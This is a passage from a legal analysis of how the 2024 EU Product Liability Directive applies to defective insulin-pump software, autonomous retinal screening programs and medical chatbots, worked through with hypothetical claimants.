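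Adults with poor eyesight also have particular needs. The FDA described a fault in the Omnipod 5 iPhone app that could duplicate a digit if the user pressed a key while holding down an entry field to magnify it.

Sensors lose their connection from time to time, and a pump designed to work with them has to handle that, though the pump company may still blame the sensor company for the lost signal. Some faults appear only when two companies' products are used together. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026* lists 122,958 Tandem pumps whose software might give an unexpected automatic bolus when paired with Dexcom's G7 sensor. If the boy's lawyers are unsure which product failed, they can sue both companies, though each is liable only if its own product was defective. Since the pump company is American, they can also sue its authorised representative in the EU.

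The boy can also argue from the phone's failure to alert his parents, because a court must consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and the alert had no other purpose. The company could reply that the pump's own alarm worked, but that is a weak answer if it advertised the app as a way for parents to sleep in another room.

A recall does not create a presumption of defect, but this one identifies the faulty version and describes the error, and the parents could not have discovered that much by themselves.

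### Obtaining the company's records

Under Article 9, a court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence once the boy has presented enough facts and evidence to make his claim plausible. The directive does not define plausibility, but it must be a lower standard than showing that a defect is likely, since Article 10 applies the likelihood standard to claimants who still have difficulty proving their case after disclosure. The pump's record of the night, the hospital notes and the recall notice should be enough. Without the notice his case would be weaker, but he could still point out that the pump gave extra insulin to a child whose glucose was falling fast.

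He could ask for the part of the program that calculates trends, the tests with interrupted signals, and other customers' complaints. The court can require the company to create documents, such as a sorted table of the complaints. It can also order the company to present technical material in an easily understandable form, if the cost is proportionate. A ten-page explanation of the trend calculation may help the family more than the whole source code.

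The directive limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, so a request for every email about the pump since 2020 would probably fail. The employers' federation BusinessEurope had urged legislators not to encourage "fishing expeditions". A court can protect trade secrets by restricting who reads the documents or attends the hearing. The company can also seek evidence from the family if it shows a need for it, and might want to examine the phone to find out why the app crashed. National law decides how specific a request must be and whether people outside the lawsuit have to disclose anything, so the family may be unable to get the sensor company's records unless that company is also a defendant.

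If the company does not disclose relevant evidence as ordered, the court must presume that the pump was defective. Article 10 uses the word "shall", although Clifford Chance's *AI-enabled medical devices* (2026) says that this "may" follow. The company can't disclose a log that the pump never kept. But if EU or national law required the pump to keep one, the missing log also creates a presumption of defect, because the pump doesn't meet a mandatory safety requirement. That presumption applies only if the requirement was intended to protect against the risk of the damage the claimant suffered, so a breach of the rules on electric shocks wouldn't help the boy's claim.

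### Obvious malfunctions

A court must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's example is an exploding glass bottle. A pump that empties its reservoir into a sleeping patient would surely qualify.

The boy's 1.2-unit dose would probably not count as an obvious malfunction. It was normal for him and the pump was running, so only somebody who knew his true glucose trend could tell that the dose was wrong. The European Parliament and Council had in mind cases where the existence of a defect is "undisputed", and the company would certainly dispute this one, even if the boy's lawyers argued that the malfunction is obvious to anyone who reads the record.

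Even a huge overdose may not look like a malfunction. When an Omnipod user typed .20 and the app displayed 20, a log that kept only the final figure would show that she had requested and confirmed 20 units, and the company could say that she had mistyped. Likewise, a pump with a flat battery looks like one that its owner forgot to charge. In these cases the claimant may need the recall notice or other users' complaints to show that there was a malfunction.

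### When a defect is only likely

Under Article 10(4), the court must presume a defect if, even after disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving it, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a defect is likely. The same rule applies to the causal link. She has to give arguments for the difficulties but doesn't have to prove them or explain how the program works. The recitals give innovative medical devices and machine learning as examples of complexity.

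An ordinary coding error might not be complex enough. An expert could feed the boy's readings into the disclosed program, see it calculate a rise, and find the faulty line. The boy would then have his proof and wouldn't need the presumption. (It might be expensive proof. Article 10(4) does not limit the difficulties to technical ones, so a claimant could argue that an expert's fee larger than her claim is itself an excessive difficulty.)

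The presumption matters more if the prediction comes from a neural network, a program that learned its calculations from examples. The expert could rerun the network and see the bad prediction, but might be unable to tell whether it was a defect or the kind of error any forecasting method sometimes makes. The boy could still show that a defect was likely, perhaps with records of similar predictions for other children after a gap.

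Once a defect is established, the court must presume that it caused the damage if that kind of damage is typical of the defect. Seizures from low glucose are typical of a defect that makes the system deliver too much insulin, but not of a sensor that reads falsely low, which makes the system deliver too little.

The directive leaves it unclear whether a defect counts as established when the court has only presumed it. If it does, a claimant who shows that a defect was likely, and that her injury was typical of it, benefits from both presumptions. Treating a presumed defect as established seems the natural reading, since an unrebutted presumption is supposed to settle the point.

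The company may rebut any of these presumptions. It would do best to run the night's readings through the corrected program. If that program also orders about 1.2 units, the error made no difference. The company might also show that the boy had spent the evening swimming, which can lower glucose for hours afterwards, or that his parents had entered a snack he never ate. If the program keeps learning, the company would need a copy of it exactly as it was that night, so it has good reason to save copies. The directive does not specify how strong a rebuttal has to be, so that will probably depend on national rules.

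### How close this comes to reversing the burden of proof

Manufacturers have objected to easing the burden of proof too far. Their trade association, MedTech Europe, accepted in its *Response to the Inception Impact Assessment* (2021) that claimants might need help with proof in certain cases. But MedTech Europe (2022) argued that easing the burden further would "fundamentally disrupt" the liability system, because an EU Court of Justice ruling already let people prove a vaccine's defect by serious, specific and consistent evidence, without scientific consensus. After the EU institutions agreed on the new law, the association complained in its *Statement on the political agreement on the revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2023) that the law lacked meaningful safeguards to confine a reversal of the burden to very specific conditions. It expected more claims and higher insurance costs.

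The European Parliament and Council answered in recital 48 that they were easing the burden of proof while "avoiding a reversal". The claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the company can contest every element, including the claimed difficulty of proving the case. Under a true reversal, the boy would need to show only that he wore the pump and was hurt, and the company would have to prove that the pump was safe.

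This is a fair account of the text, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. If nobody can explain a program, the company may be no more able to disprove a defect than the claimant was to prove one, and whoever has the burden of proof will lose. It still seems right for the company to bear that risk, because it chose the program and has most of the data about it.

The presumption's effect will differ between countries. Irish courts normally decide civil cases by asking what is more likely than not, so a rule that accepts a likely defect may change little there. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so the presumption will help the boy in Cologne much more than it would help an Irish claimant. The manufacturers' complaint is also stronger in Germany for that reason.

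### The company's defences

Article 11(1) lists the defences, all of which the company must prove. Several would quickly fail against the boy's claim. The company placed the pump on the market, and the error was already present at that time. The company could rely on legal requirements as a defence only if the law had obliged it to calculate the trend in the faulty way, and a regulator's approval does not create such an obligation.

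A subcontractor that wrote the trend calculation has its own defence if the pump company caused the defect through its instructions, for instance by telling the subcontractor to assume that no gap lasts longer than ten minutes. The pump company would still be liable.

The development risk defence would also fail. It depends on what anyone could have discovered with the most advanced accessible knowledge, not on what the company knew. Nobody tested the system by interrupting the signal at 260 mg/dL, but a tester who had done so could have found the error.

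Even a danger that surfaces long after sale may have been discoverable. *FDA recall Z-1743-2026* concerns Medtronic MiniMed pumps, which can deliver too much insulin when they are above the point where the insulin enters the body, and too little when they are below it. Gravity causes this by changing the liquid's pressure, an effect physicists have understood since the seventeenth century. A company facing a European claim about this error would need to show something more specific, perhaps that no available instrument could have measured such a small change in flow.

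### Behaviour learned after the sale

How the development risk defence applies to a learning algorithm is less clear. In a hypothetical version of the case, the boy's pump was sound in April 2027 but kept learning from his readings. He often ate breakfast soon after the sensor reconnected, and by the summer of 2028 the program had learned to expect a rise in glucose after every gap in the readings. One night it gives him insulin because it predicts a rise, and he has a seizure. The company argues that nobody could have discovered the problem in 2027 because the program did not learn this pattern until 2028.

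The text gives some support for this. Article 11(2) removes the defence that a defect arose after sale, but doesn't mention the development risk defence, which therefore remains available for software. Article 11(1) also refers to the state of knowledge when the product was placed on the market "or" while it was within the manufacturer's control. The company could read the "or" as letting it rely on the date of sale.

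Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company that can still update a pump must prove that the defect remained undiscoverable throughout that period. This reading makes better sense, since otherwise a company could ignore whatever it learned after the sale. If other children's pumps had been giving extra insulin after gaps for weeks, and sending their records to the company's server, the defect was discoverable before the boy's seizure.

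The result also depends on how the court describes the defect. If the defect is the pattern the program learned from this boy's breakfasts, perhaps nobody could have discovered it before that night. If it is the lack of a limit on what the program could learn to do, engineers could have discovered it in 2027.

The broader description seems better. General knowledge of the danger was enough to defeat this defence in the blood case, and developers know in general that a learning program can learn the wrong thing. The narrower description would also let a company escape liability by building a program too unpredictable to test, which is hard to reconcile with the recital on unexpected behaviour.

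The defence could still succeed if the danger itself was new to science. For example, a new medicine might distort the sensor's readings in a way that no researcher had yet described, and the program might learn from those readings.

Member states can also exclude the defence for specific categories of product, which could include insulin-dosing software, if the exclusion is proportionate and in the public interest. The state must first notify the European Commission and wait up to six months for its opinion.

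### An update that nobody installed

If the company had corrected the original error in September 2027, a month before the boy's first seizure, but nobody had installed the update, the company would still be liable in principle because the pump was defective when it was sold. However, under Article 13, a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person was negligent in not installing the update.

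Whether an adult user was negligent would depend on what the company told her and how easily she could act on it. A message about "bug fixes and improvements" would give her no idea of the danger. If the company warned her of an overdose and she dismissed the message every day for a month, a court might reduce her award heavily. Failing to install an update should count against her only if the update could have prevented the harm. Somebody who never installed the first correction to the t:connect app might have had a flat battery even if she had installed it.

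Insulet largely avoided this problem by making its app unavailable until users updated it. That protects them from the error, but it could leave someone on a long flight without the app that controls her insulin. A company that does this needs to give good warning and make sure users have another way to take insulin.

A user who confirms a wrong dose on the screen may be partly at fault. A maker should foresee that a user who is half asleep might type .2 and approve 2. Approving 20 is harder to excuse if she has never taken more than 5, but the company whose app changed the number should still bear most of the loss.

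The boy in Cologne did nothing wrong, but his parents ignored the update. Article 13 covers only the fault of the injured person and of anyone for whom that person is responsible, and a six-year-old is not responsible for his parents. On that wording, the parents are third parties, and their mistakes do not reduce what the company owes the boy. But the directive leaves rights of contribution to national law, so the company might be able to recover part of the money from them.

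## Missed disease in autonomous diagnosis

The pump that injured the boy in Cologne had a coding error, which an expert could find and the company could correct. A diagnostic program may contain no such error and still miss disease in some patients, because it estimates from an image whether disease is present, and some estimates are wrong. The maker usually knows roughly how often this happens, and may have told regulators and clinics. If everyone who sold or bought a program expected it to miss about one diseased patient in eight, a patient whose disease it missed will need more evidence than the wrong result to show that the program was defective.

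### Programs that read the retina

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It affects about a third of people with diabetes. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026), systematic screening prevents 95% of the resulting loss of sight, but there are too few eye specialists, and many patients never go to one.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first program in any medical specialty to diagnose disease on its own. Digital Diagnostics now sells it as LumineticsCore and reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used it. Clinic staff photograph the patient's eyes, and the program gives a result immediately. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* (2023) explains that no specialist has to read the photographs.

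Abràmoff and colleagues' *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018) describes the trial behind the authorisation. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff ran the program after standard training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs of the same eyes and scanned the layers of the retina. Experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these images, and the researchers used the grades as the reference standard.

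By that measure, 198 participants had more than mild retinopathy or swelling at the centre of the retina. The program found 87.2% of them (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7% of the people without the disease (its specificity). The researchers had set targets in advance, 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. The margin of error for sensitivity ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be a little below the target.

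Newer programs compete with it. EyeArt, which the FDA cleared in 2020, found 95.7% of the disease that needed referral in 30,405 screening episodes in England, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* (2026). Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues tested another program, AEYE-DS, in three trials with more than 1,200 patients (*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, 2026).

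These programs determine who should see a specialist, so somebody usually checks a positive result, but nobody checks a negative one. Some chest X-ray programs similarly issue the final report when they find nothing abnormal and send every other film to a radiologist. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* notes that removing the clinician lets a clinic examine more people but gives up any continual feedback. A maker may therefore learn very little about the disease its program misses.

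### Thirty missed patients in a thousand

Suppose that in 2028 clinics in Austria examine 1,000 people with diabetes, using a program as accurate as IDx-DR was in its trial. Suppose also that 238 of them have more than mild retinopathy, the same proportion as in the trial.

- People with the disease: 238
- Found by the program: 238 × 0.872 ≈ 208
- Missed: 238 − 208 = 30
- Healthy people referred by mistake: 762 × 0.093 ≈ 71

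The program clears 721 people, and about one in 24 of them has the disease. Given the trial's margin of error, the number missed could be from 21 to 43. That number also depends on how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. If only a tenth of them had it, the same program would miss 13 cases.

Most of the 30 may have no claim, because a wrong answer is not damage in itself. Doctors recommend an eye examination every year, and many of these patients will return before their sight has changed. Suppose that five lose some sight before anybody discovers the disease, and that treatment would have come too late for one of them in any case. The other four could have kept their sight if the program had been right. One of them is a 58-year-old bus driver who loses the central vision in her left eye.

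The patients who kept their sight cannot claim just for the fright of learning that they had been at risk. The 2024 directive covers psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, and is intended for harm that affects general health and could require treatment. The 71 healthy people lost an afternoon and perhaps a day's pay, but the directive does not compensate for those losses alone.

Retinal disease can progress slowly, so some patients may discover their injury long after the examination. The directive extends the usual ten-year limit for suing to 25 years if the injury emerged too slowly for the patient to sue in time.

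In *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024), the law professor Gerhard Wagner argues that a product is unsafe if its failure to work harms somebody's health, and he cites the directive's provision on products meant to prevent damage. He therefore rejects the distinction the company might draw between hurting the bus driver's eye and only failing to help her. People use a screening program, like a smoke alarm, to get a warning while there is still time to act.

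### What to compare the program with

The bus driver still has to show that people were entitled to expect a better program, and the directive does not specify what a court should compare the program with. The table gives five possible comparisons for the same 1,000 patients. The figures for the family doctor and the eye specialist are assumptions chosen to illustrate the comparison.

| Comparison | Share of disease found | Patients missed |
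|---|---|---|
| Family doctor | 60% | 95 |
| Eye specialist | 92% | 19 |
| Rival program (EyeArt's English result) | 95.7% | 10 |
| The maker's advertised accuracy | 87.2% | 30 |
| No errors | 100% | 0 |

A family doctor who cannot judge a retina refers the patient to a specialist who can. If the clinic bought the program to replace those referrals, it is fairer to compare the program with the specialist than with the family doctor. The company would like the comparison with family doctors, since its program works in their clinics and misses disease in far fewer patients than they would.

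In some places, patients would not be examined without the program. In a randomised trial by Wolf and colleagues, which *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* also describes, an autonomous program raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. If only half of the 1,000 patients would visit a specialist, the specialist would find about 109 cases, while the program finds 208. This is an excellent reason for a health service to buy the program, but a weaker answer to the bus driver, because she would have kept her appointment with a specialist.

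How much the wider benefit counts may depend on the country. Germany's Federal Court of Justice weighs costs and benefits in design cases, and the later English judges did the same for hip implants. According to Wagner, France's highest civil court has refused to weigh a medicine's benefits against its risks when deciding whether it is defective. If a French court took the same view of software, it would give the company less credit for the patients the software had helped.

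On the assumed figures, the program misses 11 more patients than an eye specialist would. The real difference is uncertain because the trial compared the program with expert readers who had much better pictures, and a specialist in an ordinary clinic would miss some of what those readers saw. The company could still commit itself to a specialist's standard by what it tells patients. The published trial report describes bringing "specialty-level diagnostics" to primary care, and a company that repeats such a phrase in its advertising invites patients to rely on it.

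Even if the court accepts this comparison, the bus driver would have trouble proving causation. If we assume that specialists and the program find the same eyes hard to diagnose, a specialist would also have missed 19 of the 30 patients the program missed. The program's inferiority therefore explains only 11 of the 30 missed diagnoses, and the chance that it explains hers is about 37%. In a country where she has to prove that the defect more likely than not caused her missed diagnosis, she could show a defect and still lose.

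The patient may still be able to prove her case with the photograph of her eye. An expert could mix it with a hundred others and ask several specialists to grade them all, without telling the specialists which patient went blind. If nearly all the specialists see disease in her photograph, the court no longer needs to rely on the odds.

A rival program that finds 95.7% of the disease, as EyeArt did in England, would miss only 10 patients and so avoid about 20 of the 30 wrong answers. An expert could also run the bus driver's photograph through EyeArt. But the English result does not prove that EyeArt would beat IDx-DR on the same eyes. It came from different patients, and the English researchers counted disease that needed referral, which may not match the American trial's definition.

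One expensive rival that finds 96% would not make the program defective. But if every established program finds about 96%, the company will have trouble explaining why people should expect only 87%. Since the company can still update its program, the relevant rivals are probably those on the market when the bus driver had her examination, rather than when the company first offered it.

The program in the example is as accurate as its maker advertised. Suppose instead that it detects only 78% of cases in ordinary clinics, because busy staff take worse photographs than the trained operators in the trial did. It then misses 52 patients with the disease, 22 more than expected from the advertised accuracy. The company could foresee hurried staff and poor photographs, so it cannot easily blame the clinics, particularly if the program could have rejected a blurred photograph and prompted staff to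 take another.

An accurate advertisement does not by itself defeat a defect claim. Otherwise a company could avoid liability for a very bad program by admitting that it finds only 60% of disease. The patient may also never see that figure. She sees a line on a printout, and "no retinopathy" is a stronger assurance than "no more than mild retinopathy found; return within a year".

Burton held that patients were entitled to blood free from infection, partly because nobody had told them of the risk. A patient whom the program cleared could likewise argue that they were entitled to a diagnosis free from errors, because nobody had told them it might miss disease. On this standard, all four patients who lost sight unnecessarily would win.

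Any test can avoid missing disease by referring everybody, but it would then be useless. A program gives each photograph a score and refers the patient if the score passes a threshold. If the company lowered the threshold until the program found 95% of the disease, it might correctly clear only 75% of healthy people. It would then miss 12 patients with disease instead of 30, but refer 191 healthy people instead of 71. Wagner argues more generally in *Liability Rules for the Digital Age* (2022) that most people expect "safety" without ever having thought about how much of it they want or what it costs.

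The specialist and the established rivals seem the best comparisons because they show what a patient loses when a clinic uses this program. Both are also achievable, unlike a standard of no errors.

### When one group fares worse

A program can have a good overall detection rate and still miss far more disease in one group of patients than in others. Suppose that 38 of the 238 patients with disease have darkly pigmented retinas, which give less contrast in photographs. The program finds the disease in 26 of them and in 182 of the other 200, for the same total as before, 208 of 238. It misses the disease in 32% of the first group but only 9% of the second.

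A trial as large as IDx-DR's might not reveal such a difference. About 16% of its participants were Hispanic. If the disease was as common among them as among the other participants, only about 32 of them had it. A sensitivity of 87% measured in 32 people has a margin of error of roughly 12 percentage points. To measure how well a program works for a smaller group, a company has to recruit more people from that group or combine several studies.

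Article 7 requires a court to consider the specific needs of the intended users. If the company sells its program for all adults with diabetes, those with dark retinas are entitled to a program that is reasonably safe for them too. The company might point out that the standard refers to the public at large and not to any particular person, but the public includes everybody for whom the company sells the program. No program is equally accurate for everyone, so a court could overlook a difference of one or two percentage points, but a difference of 23 points is much harder to defend.

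A missed diagnosis is even harder to defend if there was a simple way to prevent it. In the trial, IDx-DR gave no result for about 4% of participants. If a photograph is too dark, a program could likewise decline to clear the patient and refer them to a specialist. This would be less convenient for the company and might make its overall figures look worse, but fewer people would be falsely reassured.

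This kind of defect also makes causation easier to prove. If the program had worked as well for dark retinas as for others, it would have missed three or four of the 38 patients instead of 12. The weakness therefore accounts for more than two thirds of the wrong answers in that group. The 18 missed patients with lighter retinas cannot rely on this defect because, although they used the same program, the defect did not cause their injuries.

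Discrimination alone is not damage under the directive. If the program finds disease in a man with dark retinas, he has no claim under the directive for having faced a greater risk of a missed diagnosis than other patients, although he may have one under other laws.

A group may also fare worse because of its clinic's budget. Digital Diagnostics tested a newer version, LumineticsGo, at eight American clinics in 2023. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024) reports that this version uses a cheaper handheld camera, which takes one picture of each eye instead of two, with less contrast and less of the retina in view. A cheaper camera lets clinics offer examinations they otherwise could not. If it also caused the program to miss more disease, their patients would bear the extra risk, and a court would have to decide how much of it they should accept in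 return for being examined at all.

### Whether a known error rate can be a defect

Legal scholars disagree about whether the idea of a defect suits autonomous diagnostic programs. Jean-Sébastien Borghetti, a French scholar of product liability, is among those who find it difficult to apply a test of expectations to AI. His paper "How can Artificial Intelligence be Defective?" appeared in a 2019 collection edited by Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer.

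*Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, an article on the American Law Institute's blog, The ALI Adviser, explains part of the difficulty. A court can tell when an airbag has malfunctioned because its maker intends it to inflate when certain physical triggers occur. AI software does not fail in the same way, because nobody wrote a list of the retinal photographs a program should classify as diseased.

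Wagner argues that a court cannot say how safe a design should be without asking what a safety measure would have cost and how much harm it would have prevented. In earlier work, he and others proposed judging an AI system by its average performance across all its users instead of by a single failure.

On that approach, whether the bus driver won would depend on the program's design. If a second photograph of each eye cost €2 per patient and revealed five more cases in every 1,000 patients, each additional case would cost €400 to find. That is very little compared with the loss of an eye, so a program designed to work without the second photograph would probably be defective. If the only available improvement cost €400,000 for each additional case, the program would probably not be defective.

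This seems right for most errors. A change that would have saved the bus driver might cause the program to miss disease in two other people, and a court that looked only at her photograph would not notice. But average accuracy is a poor guide to some errors. Programs do not always struggle with the same pictures as people, so one may match specialists overall and still clear an eye with so much bleeding that any medical student would have referred it. A court could find that people are entitled to a program that does not miss what anybody can see, and might even call the error an obvious malfunction and presume a defect.

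The standard may also depend on how the developers built the program. Lerch suggests in *All Agents Created Equal?* (2023) that the law may hold programs made from written rules to stricter safety standards than those that learn from examples. That might make sense if rules are easier to check, but it would be a strange result for patients. A company could lower the standard by choosing a method it understands less well, even though the bus driver's eye matters just as much under either method.

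Some critics of the European Commission's 2022 proposal for the directive imagined a program that reads X-rays without human review and clears a patient who is plainly ill. The maker has followed every safety rule and told patients about the risks, and nobody can explain the program's mistake. The critics feared that a court might then find no defect, partly because it might regard the program's reasoning as outside the maker's control. If neither the maker nor the hospital had been careless, the patient would get no compensation, although she could have sued a careless radiologist for the same mistake.

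The final directive resolves some of this, since the maker's control depends on whether it can supply updates, not on whether it can explain the program's reasoning. Neither the warnings nor the maker's compliance with the safety rules would rule out a defect. The comparison with the radiologist also overstates how well the old system protected patients. A patient can recover damages from a radiologist only if the radiologist fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and competent radiologists miss disease too.

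If people are entitled to a program that finds 87% of disease, and this one does, the four patients who lost their sight bear the loss themselves. Mayrhofer, in *Product Liability in the Age of AI*, sees significant limits to defect-based liability for AI and would add "truly" strict liability for particularly dangerous products. Nguyen (2026), in *The Applicability of Product Liability to Artificial Intelligence Systems*, argues that Australia should rebuild its test of defectiveness to suit AI.

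### When a doctor checks the result

Suppose the bus driver's clinic had asked a doctor to look at each photograph after the program read it. The program cleared her, and the doctor glanced at her photograph and agreed. If the program was defective, its mistake and the doctor's both contributed to her injury.

Article 13 treats the doctor like any other third party. If the bus driver's loss is €90,000, the company owes her all of it, even if the judge thinks the doctor was mostly to blame. The European Parliament and Council justified this rule as consumer protection, and it spares the patient a long argument about how to divide the blame.

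The rule helps her only if the program was defective and the defect was one of the causes of the harm. The company can use the doctor's role to dispute both points. It may argue that it sold the program as a second opinion, so people were entitled to expect less of it. That argument is weak if the company could foresee that doctors would approve results without really looking.

The safety that people are entitled to expect from a diagnostic program depends partly on whether a doctor can check its answers. When a program diagnoses disease from a photograph of a retina, a trained doctor can look at the photograph and form her own view. Other programs predict where a cancer began from a large number of genetic features, and a doctor cannot test that answer by looking at the same data. Her approval then adds little safety, so it should not much lower the safety that people are entitled to expect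 from the program.

The company may argue that the doctor's decision was so poor that it alone caused the injury. The directive does not define causation, and national courts may disagree about when a later mistake breaks the causal link between the defect and the injury. An ordinary oversight by the doctor should not break it, since a clinic buys such a program partly so that its doctors can rely on it.

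The doctor may not be liable. *Artificial intelligence in neuro-oncology* (2026) explains that doctors do not guarantee their devices against technical errors, and that the profession has not yet developed standards for using AI. It adds that doctors can hardly recognise an error in a program whose reasoning they cannot follow. A patient who sues only the doctor therefore runs a considerable risk of losing, even if the program's answer was clearly wrong.

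If the program correctly reports disease and the doctor overrides it, the patient would normally have to sue the doctor or the clinic in negligence. She might still have an argument against the company if the program raised so many false alarms that doctors had stopped believing it. If 100 of 1,000 patients have the disease, a program with IDx-DR's accuracy finds 87 of them and raises 84 false alarms. A doctor who finds no disease after almost half of the warnings may start to dismiss them too quickly. But this claim would be difficult, because the easiest way for the company to reduce false alarms would be to let the program miss more disease.

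Some companies allocate liability by contract. The maker of IDx-DR agreed to take on liability in place of the clinicians who use it, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls innovative but exceptional. Such a contract can determine whether the company or the clinic pays, but not how much a patient in the EU can claim.

If the bus driver's printout said to return within a year and she stayed away for three, the company could argue that she was partly at fault. But if it said only that her eyes were healthy, she would have a good answer, since that would explain why she did not go back.

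## Medical advice from chatbots

The company behind the bus driver's retinal program sold it to diagnose disease. Most companies that sell chatbots avoid making such a claim, although people often ask chatbots medical questions. If someone is harmed by following a wrong answer, the company can argue that it only provided information, which is not a product, and that it told the user not to rely on the answer. EU law somewhat supports the argument about information, but gives much less support to the disclaimer.

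### Chatbots that advise and chatbots that act

In January 2026 OpenAI added a separate health section to ChatGPT. *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) describes how users can connect their medical records and apps such as Apple Health, so that the answers take account of their test results and history. By OpenAI's count, more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. The company wanted the section to help them understand lab results, prepare for appointments and plan their diets, but said it was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At first OpenAI did not offer it in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK.

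OpenAI tested the underlying model with HealthBench, which scores answers against criteria that doctors wrote. The criteria include whether an answer directs a seriously ill person to a doctor, so the test is closer to real use than a medical exam. But OpenAI created both the test and the chatbot, and a court could not tell from an average score how often the chatbot gives dangerous advice.

Doctronic, another American company, has a chatbot that renews prescriptions in Utah. The state waived its usual rules for a 12-month trial. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, describes how it works. A patient confirms her identity on a website and answers questions about her medicines and medical history. The chatbot checks a national pharmacy database and, if it finds no problem, can send the renewal to her pharmacy. Otherwise it passes her to a doctor. It can renew prescriptions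 for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the chatbot cannot prescribe a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

Doctronic's chatbot was not yet autonomous in the summer of 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that doctors were still reviewing every case after seven months, but would check only 10% in the next phase. By October, Utah also had pilots with three other companies, Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

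Results from Doctronic's first five months give some idea of what might happen without the doctors. The chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first doctor to review a recommendation agreed 91% of the time, and at least one of two doctors agreed 97% of the time. At those rates, a chatbot acting alone on 1,000 requests would renew 720 prescriptions, including about 65 that the first doctor would not have approved without more information and about 22 that neither doctor would have. These estimates are rough, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. A renewal that a doctor disagreed with also would not necessarily injure the patient, and Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months.

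Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time. Perrone describes the company's own study of 500 online consultations, in which the system's diagnoses matched the doctors' in 80% of cases. Neither number measures whether a renewal is safe, and a patient who reads "99%" is unlikely to notice that. If the company used the 99% figure to attract European patients, the figure would be part of the product's presentation.

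Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board objected to the pilot in a letter of 20 April. The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board's chair, Alan Smith, told Perrone that a patient's condition has often changed after six months, so a drug that was right before may no longer be. For example, a patient on blood thinners may have developed a stomach ulcer.

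### Three hours of horseradish

On 31 December 2016, an Austrian newspaper advised readers to treat rheumatic pain with grated horseradish. The columnist was a herbalist priest, according to the legal blog post *What's the worst that could happen?* (2021). The article mistakenly recommended leaving the horseradish on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and had a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher under Austria's product liability law.

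In *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled against the claimant. It held that a printed newspaper is a product, but that wrong health advice in it does not make it defective. Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Inaccurate article in newspaper is not defective product* summarises the reasoning. The advice concerned horseradish, and the newspaper was only its medium. The advice was unrelated to the newspaper's presentation or use, and was not one of its inherent characteristics.

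The court classed the advice as a service, which the 1985 directive does not cover. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021), a note by English barristers, compares the case to an earlier one in which a hospital's heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The hospital had bought the mattress from a supplier, so the hospital was only providing a service. The reader could still have sued the newspaper in negligence.

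The decision seems right. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in the European Review of Private Law, also accepts the result, though not all of the court's arguments. If every false statement in print were a product defect, publishers would be strictly liable for cookbooks, travel guides and medical textbooks.

### Information or faulty software

The 2024 directive does not remove the difficulty, because a chatbot is software that gives users information. Under recital 13, software is a product but information is not, and product liability should not apply to the content of digital files such as e-books.

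A chatbot company could therefore argue that its case is the same as the newspaper's. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to treat his sore ankle with horseradish for three hours. The advice can injure him only if he believes it and applies the horseradish, as the Austrian reader did. The European Parliament and Council also wanted claimants to have the same protection whatever technology is involved, so the company could say that the man should not have a better claim than the reader merely because he read the advice on a screen.

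The man could reply that the chatbot composed its advice, whereas the printing press had no influence on the advice it printed. According to Recital 13, software can cause damage "through its execution", and the answer he received did not exist until the program ran. Unlike the text of an e-book, it had no human author. A chatbot's purpose is to produce answers, so a tendency to produce dangerous ones looks very much like an inherent characteristic.

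The company's argument would also exclude too much. A retinal program's result is a line of text, and it harms a patient only because she or her doctor believes it. If text on a screen were always just information, the directive would not cover most diagnostic software, even though its recitals expressly mention AI systems and innovative medical devices. Recital 17 even treats the traffic data in a navigation system as a possible component of a product, so the legislators evidently accepted that a flow of information can make a product unsafe.

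But the man's argument can also go too far. If everything that software displays counted as the software's behaviour, a newspaper's app would be defective whenever an article in it was wrong, and the exclusion of information would have very little effect.

It would make sense to ask where the error arose. If the newspaper's website gives "hours" and the chatbot quotes it accurately, with a link, the chatbot has mostly passed on someone else's information. The man might still argue that the program should have detected that other sources give minutes. The software made the error if the website gives "minutes" but the chatbot's summary gives "hours", or if the chatbot invented the treatment.

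A miscalculated dose is an even clearer case of a defect. Suppose a mother asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to give her son, who weighs 44 pounds (20 kilograms). At 15 milligrams per kilogram, the right dose is 300 milligrams. If the chatbot reads 44 pounds as 44 kilograms, it recommends 660 milligrams. It would be odd to classify this answer as information when the same mistake in an insulin pump would plainly be a defect.

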